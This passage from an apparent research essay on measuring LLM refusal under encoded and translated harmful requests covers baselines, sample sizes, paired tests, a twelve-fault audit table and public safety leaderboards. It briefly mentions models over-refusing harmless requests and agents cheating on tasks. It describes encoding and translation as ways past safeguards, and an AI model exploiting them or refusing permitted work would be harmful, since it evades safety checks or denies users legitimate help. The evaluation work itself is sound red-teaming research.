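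Comparing against the same 100 requests in plaintext removes the error in this example, because the model refuses 82% of them in plaintext as well. Each point on the refusal curve should therefore be reported with the plaintext refusal rate for the same requests. This only partly solves the problem, because the requests a model can read in an encoding may also be the ones whose harm is easiest to recognise in that encoding.

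*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* compared the effects of translating different parts of a harmful request. Gemini could recover the content of only 70.4% of the prompts. The main analysis included all the requests because translation affects which prompts a model understands. An evaluation that varies decoding difficulty should also include every request, report the complete set of outcomes as its main result, and use the refusal curve to help explain that result.

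Quality checks can also affect which requests remain in the analysis. That study began with 300 harmful requests and analysed 190. None of the 45 copyright requests survived, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm did, mostly because the automated checker returned no verdict on the others. The results therefore apply to a different mix of harms from the one the researchers sampled.

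The choice of which requests to count can change which model looks safest. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To isolate the effect of translation, he counted only requests that a model had answered safely in English. On average, between 21.9% and 44.4% of these got an unsafe answer in translation, depending on the model. Migone then estimated this rate from the same replies using three different rules for which requests to include, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

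An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A handles 90 requests safely in English but 27 of those unsafely in translation (30%). Model B handles 60 safely in English but 15 of those unsafely in translation (25%), so B looks safer. Both models handle 55 of the same requests safely in English. In translation, A fails on 11 of these (20%) and B on 14 (25%), so A looks safer. A's overall rate was higher because of requests that B had already failed in English.

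Testers should choose the rule before they see the results, and report whether the ranking holds under the alternatives. Rankings are also fragile in ordinary safety tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different benchmarks and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. The most movement was in the middle of the ranking, where buyers are most likely to need a fine comparison.

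### How many requests are enough

A refusal rate *p* measured on *n* requests has a 95% margin of error of about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a rate near 0.5 measured on 100 requests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100), or about ±0.10. A harm gap combines the uncertainty of two rates, so its margin is √2 times as large, about ±0.14. Halving either margin takes four times as many requests.

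| Requests of each kind | Margin on a rate near 0.5 | Margin on the harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 |
| 200 | ±0.07 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 |
| 770 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 |

These margins are worst cases. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, testing 100 of each gives a margin of only ±0.06 on the difference between the two rates. But we should expect refusal rates near 0.5, where the margin is widest, in the middle of the difficulty range.

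Each model must produce 15,400 replies, not counting the reading tests, if testers use 770 requests of each kind in a plaintext condition, a template-only condition and eight encoded levels. Zhang and colleagues used a set of only 100 matched pairs, so testers would also have to write or collect many more. Fitting a curve reduces the number of requests needed, because every level contributes to the estimate of each midpoint.

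Choosing more informative requests would also help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, the exam-board method used in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, to eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten requests were enough to estimate a model's full score when each request was chosen based on the model's earlier replies. But a request that is informative in plaintext may not be in a cipher, so testers would first need results from many models at each level of decoding difficulty.

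#### Paired tests

Because a sweep repeats the same requests, testers can compare conditions request by request. *McNemar's test* compares two conditions using only the requests whose outcome changed between them. If the conditions had the same effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way.

In the Tülu 3 results, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99 to 94 out of 100 during training. Five outcomes changed, all in the same direction. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. In another comparison by Zhang and colleagues, between Llama and Qwen, seven outcomes differed, all in the same direction, for which the chance would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 1.6%.

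When testers measure how the harm gap changes from one condition to another, they can pair the results because each request appears in both conditions. They can't do this for a single harm gap, since the harmful and harmless requests are different texts. To estimate the margin of error for a change, testers can draw a new sample of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the change, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin. The same procedure works for the distance between the curves' midpoints, with both curves refitted each time. For the 0.26 rise in Tülu 3's look-alike harm gap, resampling gave a margin of ±0.12, compared with about ±0.14 if the requests in the two conditions had been unrelated.

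A sweep with many levels can lead to many tests, some of which will look significant by chance. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* used the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Three of its main effects were about 5.3 points each, with *p*-values of 0.013 to 0.021. After correction for six tests, all three *p*-values rose to 0.065, so none of these effects was significant. Using the distance between the midpoints as the single main result avoids most of this problem.

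#### The spread among identical models

Even identical models would get slightly different scores, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of models. If every model refused half of all requests and each was tested on its own random sample of 100, the gap would typically be about 10 points with four models and about 15 with ten.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this spread 20,000 times for their four models. For harmful plaintext requests, four identical models would typically span 8 points, and the real ones spanned 57. With look-alike letters, the real models spanned only 8 points. In the original simulation, which treated each model's results as independent, identical models produced a spread that large 12% of the time. But all the models had answered the same requests, some of which were easier to refuse than others, and accounting for this lowered the figure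 to 3%. The models did differ, but too little to support a ranking.

Repeating a test can also change its result. Even with settings meant to make output repeatable, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical the second time, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06. A sweep should therefore repeat at least one condition to measure this variation.

### Twelve faults in one evaluation

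Zhang and colleagues published a list of twelve faults they found in their own evaluation, with the check that exposed each one. The faults marked "Yes" made models look safer than the evidence justified.

| Fault | Made models look safer? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No plaintext results for comparison | Yes | Run every request in plaintext |
| No harmless requests | Yes | Add harmless requests on the same topics |
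| Harm judge detected any non-refusal | No | Test the judge on harmless requests |
| Repeated text counted as refusal | Yes | Recalculate without it |
| Harmful requests were longer on average | No | Compare requests of similar length |
| A statistically significant internal signal appeared even in unreadable text | No | Use unreadable encodings as a baseline |
| Missing measurements recorded as "not decoded" | Yes | Record them as missing |
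| Exact matching rejected good decodings | Yes | Allow small errors |
| Internal probe tested on requests used to build it | No | Keep separate test requests |
| A required check never ran on some results | Yes | Log the checks behind each number |
| Reading measured only on harmful requests | No | Measure both kinds |
| Individual verdicts not saved for every condition | No | Save them all |

Allowing small errors moved 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded". The check for repeated text had been missing, and once it was added, it rejected four of the nine results for encoded requests in the Tülu 3 training study.

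Zhang and colleagues argue that faults tend to make a model look safer, because a broken test usually reports that no attack succeeded and nobody investigates good news. The harm judge was an exception because it overstated attack success. Twelve faults in one project cannot establish a general rule, but the argument is a good reason to check for errors as carefully after a reassuring result as after an alarming one.

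One weakness that remained after all the corrections was that the researchers chose their cut-offs and encodings using the same 200 requests on which they reported results. A new sweep should set its scoring rules and levels on one set of requests and report results on another.

### What public safety tests measure

Public rankings of AI safety have started to include harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out those that depend on judgement or context.

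A combined score can still hide opposite problems. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% in English to 74% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. An average could give these models similar scores, even though the first needs to refuse more harmful requests and the second needs to refuse fewer harmless ones.

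Other public tests concentrate on harmful requests or on attacks:

- Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes results for 81 models on 400 harmful requests. The leaderboard behind them sends each request directly, without the attack methods of the original benchmark, and a classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe.
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how likely safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are to fail within one attempt, and how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.
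- FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranks models' safeguards by the cost of breaking them reliably.

Refusal rates, failure rates and attack costs are useful for judging resistance to a determined attacker, but they cannot distinguish a model that recognised a harmful request from one that could not read it. The simplest improvement would be to publish a score for how well the model reads the text beside each result on encoded text or a low-resource language.

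### Releasing the test

A completed sweep would show the difficulty at which each model gives the most harmful help, which both developers and attackers could use. The developer should therefore receive the detailed results first, with time to fix the problem. The public version can include the fitted curves and the distance between midpoints without naming the encoding or level that produced the most harm.

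Most of the other material is safe to publish. Publishing the harmless requests, honesty items and format rules would let other researchers check reading, over-refusal and false decodings. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* released its labels, translation checks and analysis code, so anyone can recalculate its statistics, but it offers the full prompts and replies only on request.

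Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A difficulty sweep needs to protect its encodings as well as its requests, because a model that trains on published examples of an encoding will learn to read that encoding better, and a level that once tested partial comprehension will become easy. Testers could keep some encodings private and measure comprehension again for each new model.
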